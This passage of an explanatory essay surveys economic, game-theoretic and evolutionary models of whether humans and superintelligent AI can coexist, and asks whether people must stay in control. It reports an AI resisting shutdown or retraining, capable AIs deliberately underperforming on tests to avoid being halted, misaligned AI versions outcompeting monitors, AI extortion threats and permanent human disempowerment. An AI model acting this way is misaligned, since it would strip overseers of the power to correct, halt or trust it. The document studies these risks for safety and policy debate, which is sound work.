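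Smith expects computing power to become more valuable instead, because a richer society will find more for AI to do. His argument holds only if computing power stays scarce in a way that doesn't affect people, whose brains don't need chips.

Smith makes an exception for energy, which both people and AI need. If more energy always meant more computing power, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. He thinks this is unlikely, because chip factories are hard to build for reasons other than energy, and because most governments would step in before people starved. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres use. In the worst case, then, people would depend on a government that could still overrule the owners of AI.

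### Contracts with AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a legal way to keep the peace. Salib is a law professor and Goldstein a philosopher. They start with a company that owns an AI whose goals differ from its own. The company wants to switch the AI off or retrain it, and the AI resists because either would stop it from pursuing its goals. They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace:

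| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A peace treaty wouldn't protect people from an AI that no longer needs them, because no court would be left to enforce it if the AI overthrew humanity. A right not to be switched off is also unreliable. It benefits the AI at people's expense, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it eventually.

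Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal because little is at stake. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack. Both sides would then prefer to keep trading, as long as neither expects the other to attack first.

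There is some evidence that trade makes groups of people more peaceful towards each other. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups had broadly similar abilities, unlike people and a superintelligence.

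The calculation also treats a deal in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein expect impatience would generally just mean more deals were needed, but impatience could undo the result. If an AI valued each deal 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000 to it, and it would do better to attack.

They accept that the argument fails for an AI that has nothing to gain from trade. An AI that was short of energy, for example, would have a strong reason to seize the power supply and let people starve. But they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could ignore both the losses from a war and the benefits of trade. The AI that was short of energy might instead help people build fusion reactors, and then be short of chips. They would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep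 their abilities private, because these rights could upset the balance of power.

### Peace and being better off

A peaceful agreement can still leave people worse off than before AI. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between people and AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so it should accept any peaceful split that gives it more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, people can expect only 4% from a war, so they should accept a deal that gives them 5%, even though they had everything before AI arrived.

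The 4% is people's disagreement point, meaning how well they would do if bargaining broke down. Their no-interaction baseline is what they had before AI. Mutualism requires people to end up above that baseline, but bargaining guarantees them only the disagreement point.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a mathematical model to work out when people end up above the baseline. People and AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and their payoff is

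u_H = 1 − e^(−sx)

Here s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people hold all the resources and s is 1, so their baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI then raises s, for instance by inventing better crops and medicines.

The AI's payoff combines its own goal with the human payoff:

u_A = (1 − α) × goal output + α × u_H

α is the AI's alignment. At 0 it cares only about its own goal, and at 1 it cares only about people. Its goal output is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, provided people get at least a share x̄, which is what it takes to keep human workers and institutions going. If they get less, output falls to a fraction θ of that amount. θ is the AI's independence. At 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.

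If bargaining fails, people lose a fraction δ of their baseline. With δ at 0.8, for example, their disagreement point is about 0.13. They might lose this much in a war or by being outbid for land and energy. The AI's bargaining power, p, ranges from 0 to 1 and covers advantages such as patience and speed.

### When trade is enough

People are back at their baseline when 1 − e^(−sx) equals 1 − e^(−1), which means sx = 1, so the share they need is 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for them, they can live as well as before on 10% of the resources.

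Now take an AI that doesn't care about people at all, so α is 0. With all the resources and no human help, it produces κθ. If it gives people a share x that is at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x), so it gains from the deal only if x is below 1 − θ. People gain only if x is above 1/s. A share that benefits both sides exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, 1/s)

With s at 10 and x̄ at 0.3, both sides can gain only if θ is below 0.7. If θ is 0.5, any human share from 30% up to just under 50% leaves both better off. If θ is 0.8, giving people 30% would leave the AI with 0.7κ, less than the 0.8κ it could make alone. Giving them slightly more than 10% would put them above their baseline but wouldn't keep them productive, so the AI would get nothing in return.

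Capability doesn't appear in the condition because it multiplies what the AI makes with people and without them by the same factor. An AI could become a thousand times more capable and still have reason to trade with people, as long as it needed them just as much. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring both AI's capability and how much of the labour, chips and power behind it still requires humans.

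Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working, or what they would get if talks failed, whichever is more. If x̄ is 0.3, they still do well, with a payoff of 0.95. If x̄ is only 0.05, their payoff could be as low as 0.39, well under the baseline of 0.63. This can happen even if the AI can do nothing without them, just as a mine owner can depend completely on miners and still pay them badly.

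Comparative advantage guarantees only that people add something to what AI produces. Mutualism also requires that their contribution be worth more than the share they need. Competition between AI systems for human partners would help, but it can't raise the human share above 1 − θ, which falls to zero as AI becomes independent.

People might also keep some influence if they can do damage. If s is 10, a fully independent AI could prefer a deal that leaves people above their baseline to a breakdown, but only if they can destroy more than 10% of its potential output. Destroying 1,000 units would eliminate half the potential output of an AI with κ at 2,000, but only 1% if κ is 100,000. Even a successful threat wouldn't produce mutualism, because the AI would do better if people didn't exist.

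### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't threaten it, everything it leaves them takes away from its own goal. It will leave them better off than their baseline only if it cares enough about them.

For each extra unit of resources it gives up, it loses (1 − α)κ from its own goal and gains α times the benefit to people. At the share that restores their baseline, the benefit per unit is s/e, or about 3.68 when s is 10. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will therefore go past that share only if α × s/e is greater than (1 − α)κ. Rearranged, this is Mohseni's theorem for the alignment required:

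α > κ ÷ (κ + s/e)

With s at 10, it gives these values:

| Capability κ | Alignment α required | Weight on people compared with its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 0.96 | 27 times |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 272 times |

The figures for α depend on the units. If you measured the AI's output in units a thousand times larger, κ would be 1 instead of 1,000, and the same AI would behave the same way with an α of only 0.21. Whatever the units, if s is fixed, each tenfold rise in capability means the AI has to give people ten times as much weight relative to its own goal.

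Giving people more bargaining power would make little difference. Mohseni also proves a lower limit that holds however the two sides bargain. At the same three levels of capability, that limit is 0.61, 0.94 and 0.994.

Goodhart's law makes the requirement harder to meet, because an AI may learn to care about a measure of human wellbeing instead of wellbeing itself. If that measure puts only half its weight on people's real payoff, an AI with an α of 0.96 acts as if its α were 0.92.

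### Halting and hiding

Before AI becomes independent, people may still be able to choose between halting development to keep their present deal and continuing, then bargaining later with a stronger AI. Both sides might gain from continuing if the AI could guarantee good terms, but people have little reason to trust a promise that the AI could break once it was stronger.

Mohseni considers an example with many possible versions of the later bargain. When the AI doesn't care about people, people halt the AI in 65% of these cases even though both sides could have gained by continuing. When the AI cares more (α = 0.8), the figure rises to 86%, because the AI gives people such a good deal at the start that they have more to lose. These halts disappear once α reaches 0.998. Mohseni recommends building ways to bind AI to future terms while people can still halt it, since anything built later will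 reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

People also need to know how capable the AI is. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests, even if it is aligned. In the model, every highly capable AI hides its ability if such AIs are fairly rare, hiding has little downside for them, and it is hard enough to detect. So an AI caught hiding its ability may still be aligned. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

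### Selection among AI systems

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so it also matters which versions spread. Suppose an aligned version leaves 10% of its resources to people and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. If versions grow in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned one spreads unless its expected penalty is at least 10% of its resources. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30% of the resources of each one caught, the average penalty is 15%, which is enough. If they catch only a fifth, it is 6%, and misaligned versions spread.

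If the monitors are AI systems from the population they check, they catch fewer offenders as misalignment spreads. In this example, misaligned versions die out if they start below a third of the population and take over if they start above that. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population.

A single very generous AI wouldn't be enough to protect people, because it would keep giving its resources away while less generous systems kept theirs and grew. Eventually people would be at or below their baseline.

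This result applies only if the versions that keep the most resources spread fastest. Customers and developers now largely decide which versions spread, and they have reasons to choose systems that treat them well. Mohseni counts losing customers and being retired by the developer as penalties for a misaligned system. These penalties could weaken if AI systems became each other's main customers and developers.

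### Which people keep leverage

AI may depend on people in general without giving any particular group bargaining power. If several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Electricians around the world would have little leverage if an AI could hire any of them, but much more if they all belonged to one union.

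Mohseni gives an example in which 5% of people control what the AI depends on, such as the supply of chips. This elite stays above its baseline without alignment until θ reaches about 0.92. Everyone else needs an α of 0.81 when θ is 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. The difference at 0.5 comes entirely from assuming that the others have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Still, control over chips could keep a small group safe while leaving most people dependent on that group's goodwill.

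### Would an independent AI want what people have?

Matthew Barnett takes a more hopeful view of independent AI. In the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), his post in favour of legal rights for AI, he argues that as people matter less to the economy, they become easier to harm, but there is also less reason to harm them. For example, there is little reason to fight hunter-gatherers, because they rarely stand in the way of anything you want.

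People also harm wild animals without hostility when they clear forests. Barnett thinks humans would fare better than wild animals because they can negotiate and keep agreements, and might enhance themselves to keep up with AI. He also suggests that AI systems might want a rule against harming weaker beings, since newer systems will one day surpass them too. But they could adopt a rule that protects only AI. The ability to negotiate also offers limited protection, since hunter-gatherers could negotiate and many still lost their land to farmers.

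Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, then people are no worse off when bargaining fails, although the relationship is no longer mutualism. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a superintelligence would want the land, energy and materials that people use.

One of Barnett's critics describes how bargaining with AI could go badly for people even without a war. An AI that stood to gain from a pandemic could demand money not to start one. Both sides would be better off with the payment than with the pandemic, but another AI could make the same threat five minutes later. As people became less able to resist, the terms would get worse, until AI offered them a painless death in exchange for not fighting. Barnett replies that AI would create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if it had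 never existed, with at least a comfortable retirement. He says he hasn't fully defended this claim. It depends on some of the wealth reaching people who can no longer demand it.

Another argument for optimism is that very unequal species often coexist. Humans could do terrible damage to bees if they tried, but they look after honeybees because crops need pollination. By this argument, people who worry about the rise of superintelligence may be overlooking how useful humans could be to it.

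This is a good reply to the claim that the stronger side always destroys the weaker. But farmers keep hives because they depend on the bees, so we can't infer much from the example about an AI that needs nothing from people. Horses are a closer comparison, since most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and cars replaced them. Many wild bees have also declined as farmland replaced the meadows where they fed.

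Humans often ignore other species, such as plankton. An AI might ignore people in the same way if it wanted only to write music or play Go. But people use a lot of land and energy, so being ignored is safe only if the AI's plans don't require that land or energy.

### Insatiable goals and falling leverage

Mohseni's claim that alignment must become nearly perfect assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that as its capability grows, the value of extra resources to the AI rises without limit compared with their value to people. This is plausible if the AI has an open-ended goal, such as finding as many prime numbers as possible, but much less plausible if its only goal is to keep one hospital running.

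The assumption has a large effect. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of settings, and about 42% required an α of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, compared with none when it didn't. These percentages depend on the range of settings he chose, so they aren't probabilities. Even with a goal that can be satisfied, a highly independent AI with strong bargaining power typically needed an α of about 0.5.

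Growth could also reduce the resources needed to satisfy people. If s rises as fast as κ and both reach 1,000, the required α is 0.73 instead of 0.996. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point. Needing fewer resources also wouldn't help people if the AI didn't care about them at all, since even a very small gift would set back its own goal.

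The other main assumption is that people's leverage falls as AI improves. Mohseni defends this but doesn't derive it from the model. AI might keep needing people for a long time if new kinds of human work keep appearing, or if chip factories stay as hard to build as Smith expects. But it would stop needing them once AI and robots could do all the work, including making chips.

People's power to damage AI might last longer than Mohseni's assumption implies. If people could always disable half of an AI's chips, they could cut its output by about half, however capable it became. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources an AI wants if the AI took over. But a superintelligence might disarm the system, and people would have to live with the risk of it going off by accident.

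Laws might protect people after they lose their leverage. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that people could live on income from property, under laws that both humans and AI accept. Mohseni replies that someone has to enforce those laws. An AI enforcer would keep people safe only if it cared about them or its design forced it to obey, and either would be a form of alignment.

A possible defence of Hanson's idea is that AI systems may need property law to deal with each other, so they would be reluctant to weaken it by robbing people. This could discourage theft, but perhaps not enough. Salib and Goldstein recount that the Portuguese Inquisition took the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese, and trade suffered, but the Inquisition carried on.

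## Could human and AI populations both keep growing?

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to the New Zealand newspaper The Press, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the earth. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and thought they would probably be better off that way. Machines would need people to feed them, repair them when they were "sick" and build their young, so "it is reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly".

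Butler saw that machines might stop depending completely on people once they could reproduce by themselves, and he thought people would be eager to help them reach that point. He ended the letter by calling on people to destroy every machine.

If his argument for kindness works, population growth and symbiosis support each other, because people who are treated well can multiply and look after more machines. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao published a model that tests the argument. They find that machines' dependence on people can favour kindness, but only if people reserve their help for the machines that help them.

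### Systems that fail together

The model treats AI systems as an evolving population. Its basic unit is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. Copies with the same weights (the numbers learned in training) or the same training recipe form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

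Each copy earns resources, such as revenue. A self-directed copy spends them all on making more copies, while an aligned copy spends some on a service to people, such as public health, and so makes fewer copies. "Aligned" here describes what a system does, whatever its goals are. Each lineage passes on a fixed share of aligned behaviour to later generations.

Occasionally a failure, such as a flaw in the shared weights or a power shortage, affects a whole lineage at once. Its copies then survive only if they are restored. People can restore them, and some lineages can partly restore themselves. Targeting accuracy measures how reliably people restore aligned copies rather than self-directed ones. At 90%, they restore an aligned copy 90% of the time and a self-directed one 10% of the time. At 50%, they restore both equally often.

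When accuracy is 50%, natural selection eliminates alignment, however much AI depends on people. Suppose one lineage helps to wipe out malaria, and the larger, healthier human population can then restore more AI systems. If people restore every lineage equally, those that did nothing about malaria gain just as much without using any of their own resources. Butler overlooks this competition between machines. Each lineage does better by leaving kindness to the others, even though machines as a whole may have a reason to be kind to people.

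### Helpfulness as insurance

Accurate targeting changes this result. Suppose a self-directed copy becomes two copies in a normal cycle, and helping people reduces that growth by 10%. A failure occurs in one cycle out of 20. People then restore every aligned copy and no others, and the lineage can't restore itself.

| Aligned share | Multiplied by, in a normal cycle | Multiplied by, in a failure | Copies for each original one after 19 normal cycles and one failure |
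|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.1 | About 43,000 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.5 | About 99,000 |
| 100% | 1.8 | 1 | About 71,000 |

Each copy in the fully self-directed lineage leaves an average of 1.90 copies per cycle, the highest of any lineage, compared with 1.83 in the half-aligned lineage. But growth compounds, so a single cycle that leaves no copies ends a lineage, however many times it has doubled before.

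In the long run, selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, a measure that counts severe losses very heavily. Helping people slows growth slightly in exchange for survival after a failure. The best aligned share in this example is exactly 50%. The fully aligned lineage gives up too much growth for this protection and falls behind in the 19 normal cycles.

### When the insurance stops paying

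When people help only after failures, the aligned share that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h) ÷ (2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a failure in each cycle, c is the cost of helping, s is targeting accuracy, and h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of the restoration people can provide. Selection favours no alignment if the formula gives a number below 0, and full alignment if the number is above 1.

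In the example, p is 0.05, c is 0.10, s is 1 and h is 0, so f* is 0.5. Reducing accuracy to 90% lowers f* to 0.38, because some self-directed copies now get help without giving anything up for it. If the lineage can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can, f* falls to 0.26.

With these values of p and c, alignment disappears if accuracy is below 74%, even for a lineage that can't restore itself at all. It also disappears once self-restoration, h, reaches 0.53, even if people target their help perfectly.

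Both requirements become stricter when failures are rarer. With one failure in 50 cycles, people must be more than 86% accurate, and alignment disappears once h reaches about 0.20. So making AI infrastructure more reliable would also weaken this incentive to help people.

A lineage could become less dependent on human help by investing in its own backups. At 90% accuracy, an aligned copy gives up 10% of its resources and is 80 percentage points more likely to get human help than a self-directed one. That is 8 points of protection for each 1% of resources. If backups provide more than that, selection favours backups instead, and alignment drops straight to zero.

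Dependence can also fade without any new technology if a fixed amount of human help must be shared among more copies. Each doubling of the AI population halves the help available per copy, which doubles h. At 90% accuracy, alignment disappears once h reaches 0.32, so a lineage that starts at 0.1 passes that limit after two doublings. This dilution applies to repairs such as replacing broken hardware, but a software patch can restore every copy at once.

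People can strengthen the incentive by also rewarding aligned systems in normal times, such as with data or investment. At 90% accuracy, a reward worth 12.5% of a copy's normal growth would offset the 10% it gives up by helping, because aligned copies would receive the reward 80 percentage points more often. Selection would then favour full alignment, even in lineages that could restore themselves. But people can offer such rewards only while they have something that AI can use to multiply. The same difficulty arises in Mohseni's bargaining model.

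### Some alignment may not be enough

The aligned share that is best for a lineage may be too low for people. To compare the two, Lo and Zhao add an equation for human population growth:

human growth = growth without AI + AI's influence × (f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm)

The aligned share is f, "benefit" is the effect of aligned activity on human growth, and "harm" is the effect of self-directed activity on human growth. AI's influence rises with the number of AI copies per person, so its net effect can outweigh everything else as AI becomes very abundant.

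If self-directed activity does half as much harm as aligned activity does good, and AI's influence has no upper limit, the good outweighs the harm only if f is above one third. For the lineage that can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, selection favours some alignment if targeting accuracy is above 79%, but f exceeds one third only if accuracy is above 94%.

At 90% accuracy, about a quarter of AI activity helps people, and the human population still eventually shrinks towards zero. Above 94%, both populations grow without limit, but only because the model leaves out limits on space and energy. Both results assume that the AI population can outgrow the human population without human help, which is easy if the AI population doubles every few months.

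The harm is an assumption of the model. If self-directed AI ignored people and used nothing they needed, the harm would be zero and the human population would always grow. So this result applies only if self-directed AI does harm people and the amount of it keeps increasing.

### Who checks the machines?

Accurate targeting takes effort, because people have to find out which systems have helped them. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people make this effort and others help AI systems indiscriminately. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, targeting is a public good. People who help indiscriminately get the same benefits without the effort, so they have slightly more surviving children. The people who target their help gradually disappear, and AI alignment disappears with them.

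Careful people can persist if they receive some of the benefits of alignment privately, but there must be enough of them to start with. In the example with h at 0.1, selection favours any alignment only if at least 58% of people target their help, even if each does so perfectly. Just above that level, the private benefit may still be too small to outweigh the effort. If enough people take part, AI becomes more aligned, the private benefit grows and targeting spreads.

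This part of the model seems the least realistic because it treats careful checking as a trait that parents pass on to their children. Societies usually deal with public goods in other ways. Few diners inspect restaurant kitchens themselves, but their taxes pay for inspectors. A government could set up an agency to evaluate AI systems within a few years, long before natural selection noticeably changed people. The agency would still need steady funding from voters who might see no urgent reason for it.

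Governments could also directly control which AI systems may multiply. In the model, this can establish alignment, but it can also favour systems that only appear aligned, and its effects fade after the control ends unless people keep rewarding helpful systems.

### Growth and decline that reinforce themselves

So far, people's ability to restore AI systems has not depended on how many people there are. When it does, each population affects the other's future. More people can provide more restoration, which makes alignment more valuable to AI lineages, and more aligned AI helps the human population grow. If the human population shrinks, it provides less restoration, so AI lineages have less reason to help and the population shrinks faster.

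Chance can decide which of these happens. In one set of simulations, every run started with the same two populations, and people needed an aligned share of at least 32%. In one run, five failures in the first human generation slowed the growth of AI. This gave human numbers time to rise, and the aligned share passed 32% in the fourth generation. In another run, with only one early failure, AI multiplied before it had become aligned enough, human numbers fell, and the aligned share dropped to zero. The aligned share passed 32% within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

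The outcome is different if AI lineages can't restore themselves at all. Suppose selection favours an aligned share of only 20%, which is less than people need. As AI becomes more abundant, the human population shrinks and can restore fewer AI systems, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. With less AI, its harmful influence fades and the human population recovers. The AI population can then grow again, which may start another cycle.

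Lo and Zhao prove that the human population never falls towards zero in this case. If human help stopped, the next failure would eliminate the AI population. With a 5% chance of failure per cycle and 50 cycles in a human generation, there is a 92% chance that this would happen within one generation.

This is the part of the model closest to Butler's idea, but it protects people only crudely. People survive because harming them eventually damages AI, and billions might die in each cycle before that happens. The model also lets a population shrink to almost nothing and then recover. In reality, a few hundred scattered survivors might die out, and they certainly couldn't run a chip factory.

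### How much depends on the assumptions

No one has fitted the model to data, and for some of its numbers there is hardly any data to use. For example, there is no record of how often a shared failure would destroy every copy that nobody restored. Lo and Zhao therefore tried 400,000 combinations of values in each of several scenarios and counted how often selection favoured enough alignment for human survival:

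| Scenario | Combinations with enough alignment |
|---|---|
| Starting ranges | 2.4% |
| More frequent failures | 11.9% |
| More accurate targeting | 10.4% |
| Cheaper help | 20.1% |
| Less alignment needed | 5.5% |
| All four changes together | 99.7% |
| Starting ranges, plus a normal-time reward of 20% | 36.4% |

The percentages depend on the ranges chosen, so they are more useful for comparing scenarios and aren't probabilities that humanity will survive. No single improvement is enough, but a moderate reward in normal times helps more than any other single change. All these scenarios assume that AI can't restore itself. If it could do so a tenth as well as people can, selection would favour no alignment at all in 95% of combinations in the starting ranges.

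Another assumption is that copies in the same lineage act independently, so some can help people while others multiply. Copies of one model may instead all behave the same way, and selection would then favour either full alignment or none. With h at 0.1, the aligned share would be 100% rather than about 40% with perfect targeting, and zero rather than 26% with 90% accurate targeting.

Most of the results also depend on the assumption that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. In simulations that began with mostly aligned AI, the aligned share still averaged at least 87% over the first human generation, although it would eventually settle at between 20% and 48%. It took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least three centuries, to get close to that final level. People could therefore live their whole lives among helpful AI without knowing that its helpfulness was declining.

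AI may not evolve by natural selection at all. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that advanced AI systems may design immediate successors that have little in common with them. Lo and Zhao's argument depends on behaviour persisting across generations, because a lineage can't benefit from a habit that its successors don't share.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. Developers can select AI systems for obedience, much as farmers do with animals, which reverses Butler's picture. As in Mohseni's model of competing AI versions, this protection could weaken once AI systems do the selecting.

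Lo and Zhao also leave out planning. Their AI systems don't foresee failures, negotiate or try to influence the people who evaluate them. An AI that could do these things might keep helping people in order to protect its reputation, or might falsely persuade them that it was helping. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

### A model without competition

Chakraborty also models people and AI systems as two groups that affect each other, but keeps the size of both groups fixed. The model tracks how well each side is doing, the strength of governance and the level of conflict. Each side's gains are also self-limiting, so nothing grows forever. The model can show whether people thrive or struggle, but not whether their population grows.

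The model leaves out competition between AI lineages, which makes mutual benefit easier to reach because no rival AI can take the benefits without contributing. Lo and Zhao's result for untargeted help suggests that this omission matters a great deal. A society could have the right overall balance between people and AI and still lose it because the less helpful systems multiplied faster.

In Chakraborty's simulations, coexistence depended most on how strongly humans and AI benefited each other, followed closely by conflict arising from inequality between them. Increasing the benefit to AI helped coexistence only up to a point, after which AI came to dominate.

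The simulations also show that fast recovery from shocks is a poor sign of success unless people check what state a society has recovered to. The society without governance recovered quickly, but to a bad state with a lot of conflict. The over-governed society took 85 units of time to recover from a shock to its institutions, while the balanced one needed no more than 7.4 for any shock.

### Growth without mutual benefit

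In Lo and Zhao's model, human and AI populations can both grow while each helps the other, which would satisfy both win conditions. But growth in the human population doesn't prove that the relationship is mutually beneficial.

Suppose the human population would grow by about 10% a generation without AI, and that AI at its greatest influence would add 60 percentage points to that growth if fully aligned and subtract 30 if fully self-directed. If a quarter of AI activity is aligned, AI adds 15 points and subtracts 22.5, so the population grows by 2.5% a generation. It keeps growing forever, but by the model's measure people are worse off than they would be without AI. AI still gains from human help, so a biologist would call it a parasite. In this example, the human population grows if the aligned share is above 22%, but people benefit from AI only if that share is above 33%.

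The model assumes that the human population would grow without AI, but at 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be about 29% smaller than the last. If the same formula applies, AI has to offset both that decline and any harm it does, which raises the aligned share needed for growth from 22% to about 71%. With an aligned share between 33% and 71%, AI would help people on balance, but the population would still shrink.

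The model measures help only by its effect on the size of the human population. An AI tutor that kept millions of girls in school would therefore count as harmful if birth rates fell as a result, while a system that made contraceptives hard to get might count as aligned.

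## Must people stay in control?

A world could meet all three win conditions even if people no longer controlled it. Suppose that in 2300 the human population is 30 billion and growing slowly. People are healthy, enjoy their lives, and choose their own work, partners and homes. A superintelligence finds them useful because their reactions help it make better music and buildings. It also writes the laws, runs the economy and decides which stars to settle. People can petition it, and it often grants what they ask, but nobody can overrule or replace it.

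Without people in control, the population could still be growing, almost everyone could be flourishing, and humans and the superintelligence could both be better off than they would be without each other. Many people would hesitate to call this a success, though they might struggle to name anyone whose life was going badly.

In an essay for The New York Times, Ezra Klein imagines offering Americans a similar bargain. If they press a red button, China pulls so far ahead that they can hardly follow what is happening in science and the economy. In return, they get new medicines, cheap energy, wonderful entertainment and perhaps a life without work, but they can never take control back. Klein thinks many people in the AI industry hope for a more extreme version of this, with AI in China's place.

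Reluctance to press the button may come partly from distrust of China's government. Danes already live well in a world whose direction larger countries mostly decide. But Denmark has its own parliament, and Danes, unlike the people of 2300, can vote out a government that serves them badly.

### Why control might be essential

The practical argument for control is that it lets people correct mistakes. A superintelligence that cared about people could still be wrong about what children need, or its goals could shift over centuries of rewriting its own code. People who could overrule it would have a chance to fix either problem. Without that power, they would have to hope it noticed the problem itself, and they would depend on it for most of their evidence about how things were going.

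Self-government may also be part of a good life. A man whose mother chose his career, house and wife might have no complaint about her choices and still have missed something. A society that never made its own decisions could miss something similar, even if its members chose their own careers.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes rule by a superintelligence with only slight goodwill towards people. It could keep them in comfort using very little of its resources. It would have no use for their labour, so it would lack the reason farmers have for making animals suffer in factory farms. It could also rule without coercion, just as the laws of physics govern everything people do without overriding their will. But people would lose their claim to most of the matter and energy within reach, and the little they kept would never be enough for any of them to grow into a mind as powerful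 as the ones in charge.

The comparison with physics is not very reassuring, because gravity doesn't respond to people's plans. A ruler that foresaw a rebellion could rearrange people's lives so that nobody ever thought of one, and their choices would still feel free.

The economist Jakub Growiec argued in January 2026 that staying in control is among humanity's deepest aims. He observes that people try to survive, have children, gather resources, use them efficiently and find better ways of doing all this, which he sums up as maximising control over their surroundings. He infers that humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, though nobody can know it fully, would be to have as much of the universe as possible at its disposal and be subordinate to no one. In his view, dying out or losing control of its own fate would therefore conflict with what humanity wants, even if successionists welcomed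 that outcome.

Growiec argues that until roughly the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, people pursued this drive for control mainly by increasing their numbers as much as they could. Later they put more effort into educating themselves and their children, and now they also accumulate computing power. If he is right, a growing population used to be a fair sign that people were gaining control, but the world of 2300 shows how the two could separate. They may have begun to separate already, since contraception gave people more control over their own lives and helped lower birth rates.

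The argument is weakest where it infers what people ultimately want from what they pursue. Control helps with almost any goal, so people would seek it even if they valued it only as a means. Growiec accepts that everything known about humanity's extrapolated wishes comes from instrumental goals like this one. Someone who wanted control only to be healthy and safe might happily give it up to a superintelligence that reliably kept them healthy and safe.

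Growiec also believes that even a bloodless and apparently good takeover could turn out to be dystopian, though he calls this an intuition he can't prove. This intuition is in some tension with his view that a future under a superintelligence is good only if the superintelligence carries out humanity's extrapolated wishes. If those wishes include staying in control, it would have to hand control back.

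### What OpenAI and Microsoft propose

A statement OpenAI published on 30 November 2026 makes human control a condition of building superintelligence at all. Sam Altman wrote it with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They also reject a gradual handover to AI. Elon Musk, who expects people to lose control within about ten years, had remarked that Labradors are pretty happy, but Altman said, "I don't want to be a Labrador," as quoted in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

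OpenAI proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. It argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model.

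OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 10 equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is a reasonable way to rank models tested on the same text, but it is less useful for comparing them with people, who are poor at guessing the next word and fell behind language models at it years ago. A limit relative to people would need another scale, and OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

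Growiec doubts that developers can stop at a safe level. He thinks people will lose control once AI can act on long-term plans better than they can, replace human thinking instead of adding to it, or improve itself. Nobody knows where these thresholds lie, so people may learn too late that AI has crossed one. OpenAI's focus on monitoring partly addresses this concern, because developers could notice that they no longer understand a model before it takes control of anything.

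Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, thinks much of the technology industry already assumes that people will lose control. His personal essay on OpenAI's website, *The Silent Consensus*, is named for this mostly unspoken expectation that human primacy will end. He sees plenty of hopeful visions of flying cars and nuclear fusion, but few of how institutions will work. He doesn't claim to know what would follow a loss of control. People might live very well if machines held them in high regard, or they might become irrelevant, perhaps with a few humans holding extraordinary power.

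Ball presented these ideas in a Harvard lecture in October, defending what he called "human chauvinism", according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. He argued that people built civilisation, so they are entitled to keep running it, even if AI systems join the conversation. This seems a good reason not to push people out, but it is a weaker reason for them never to hand over power, since the founders of a company can choose to retire.

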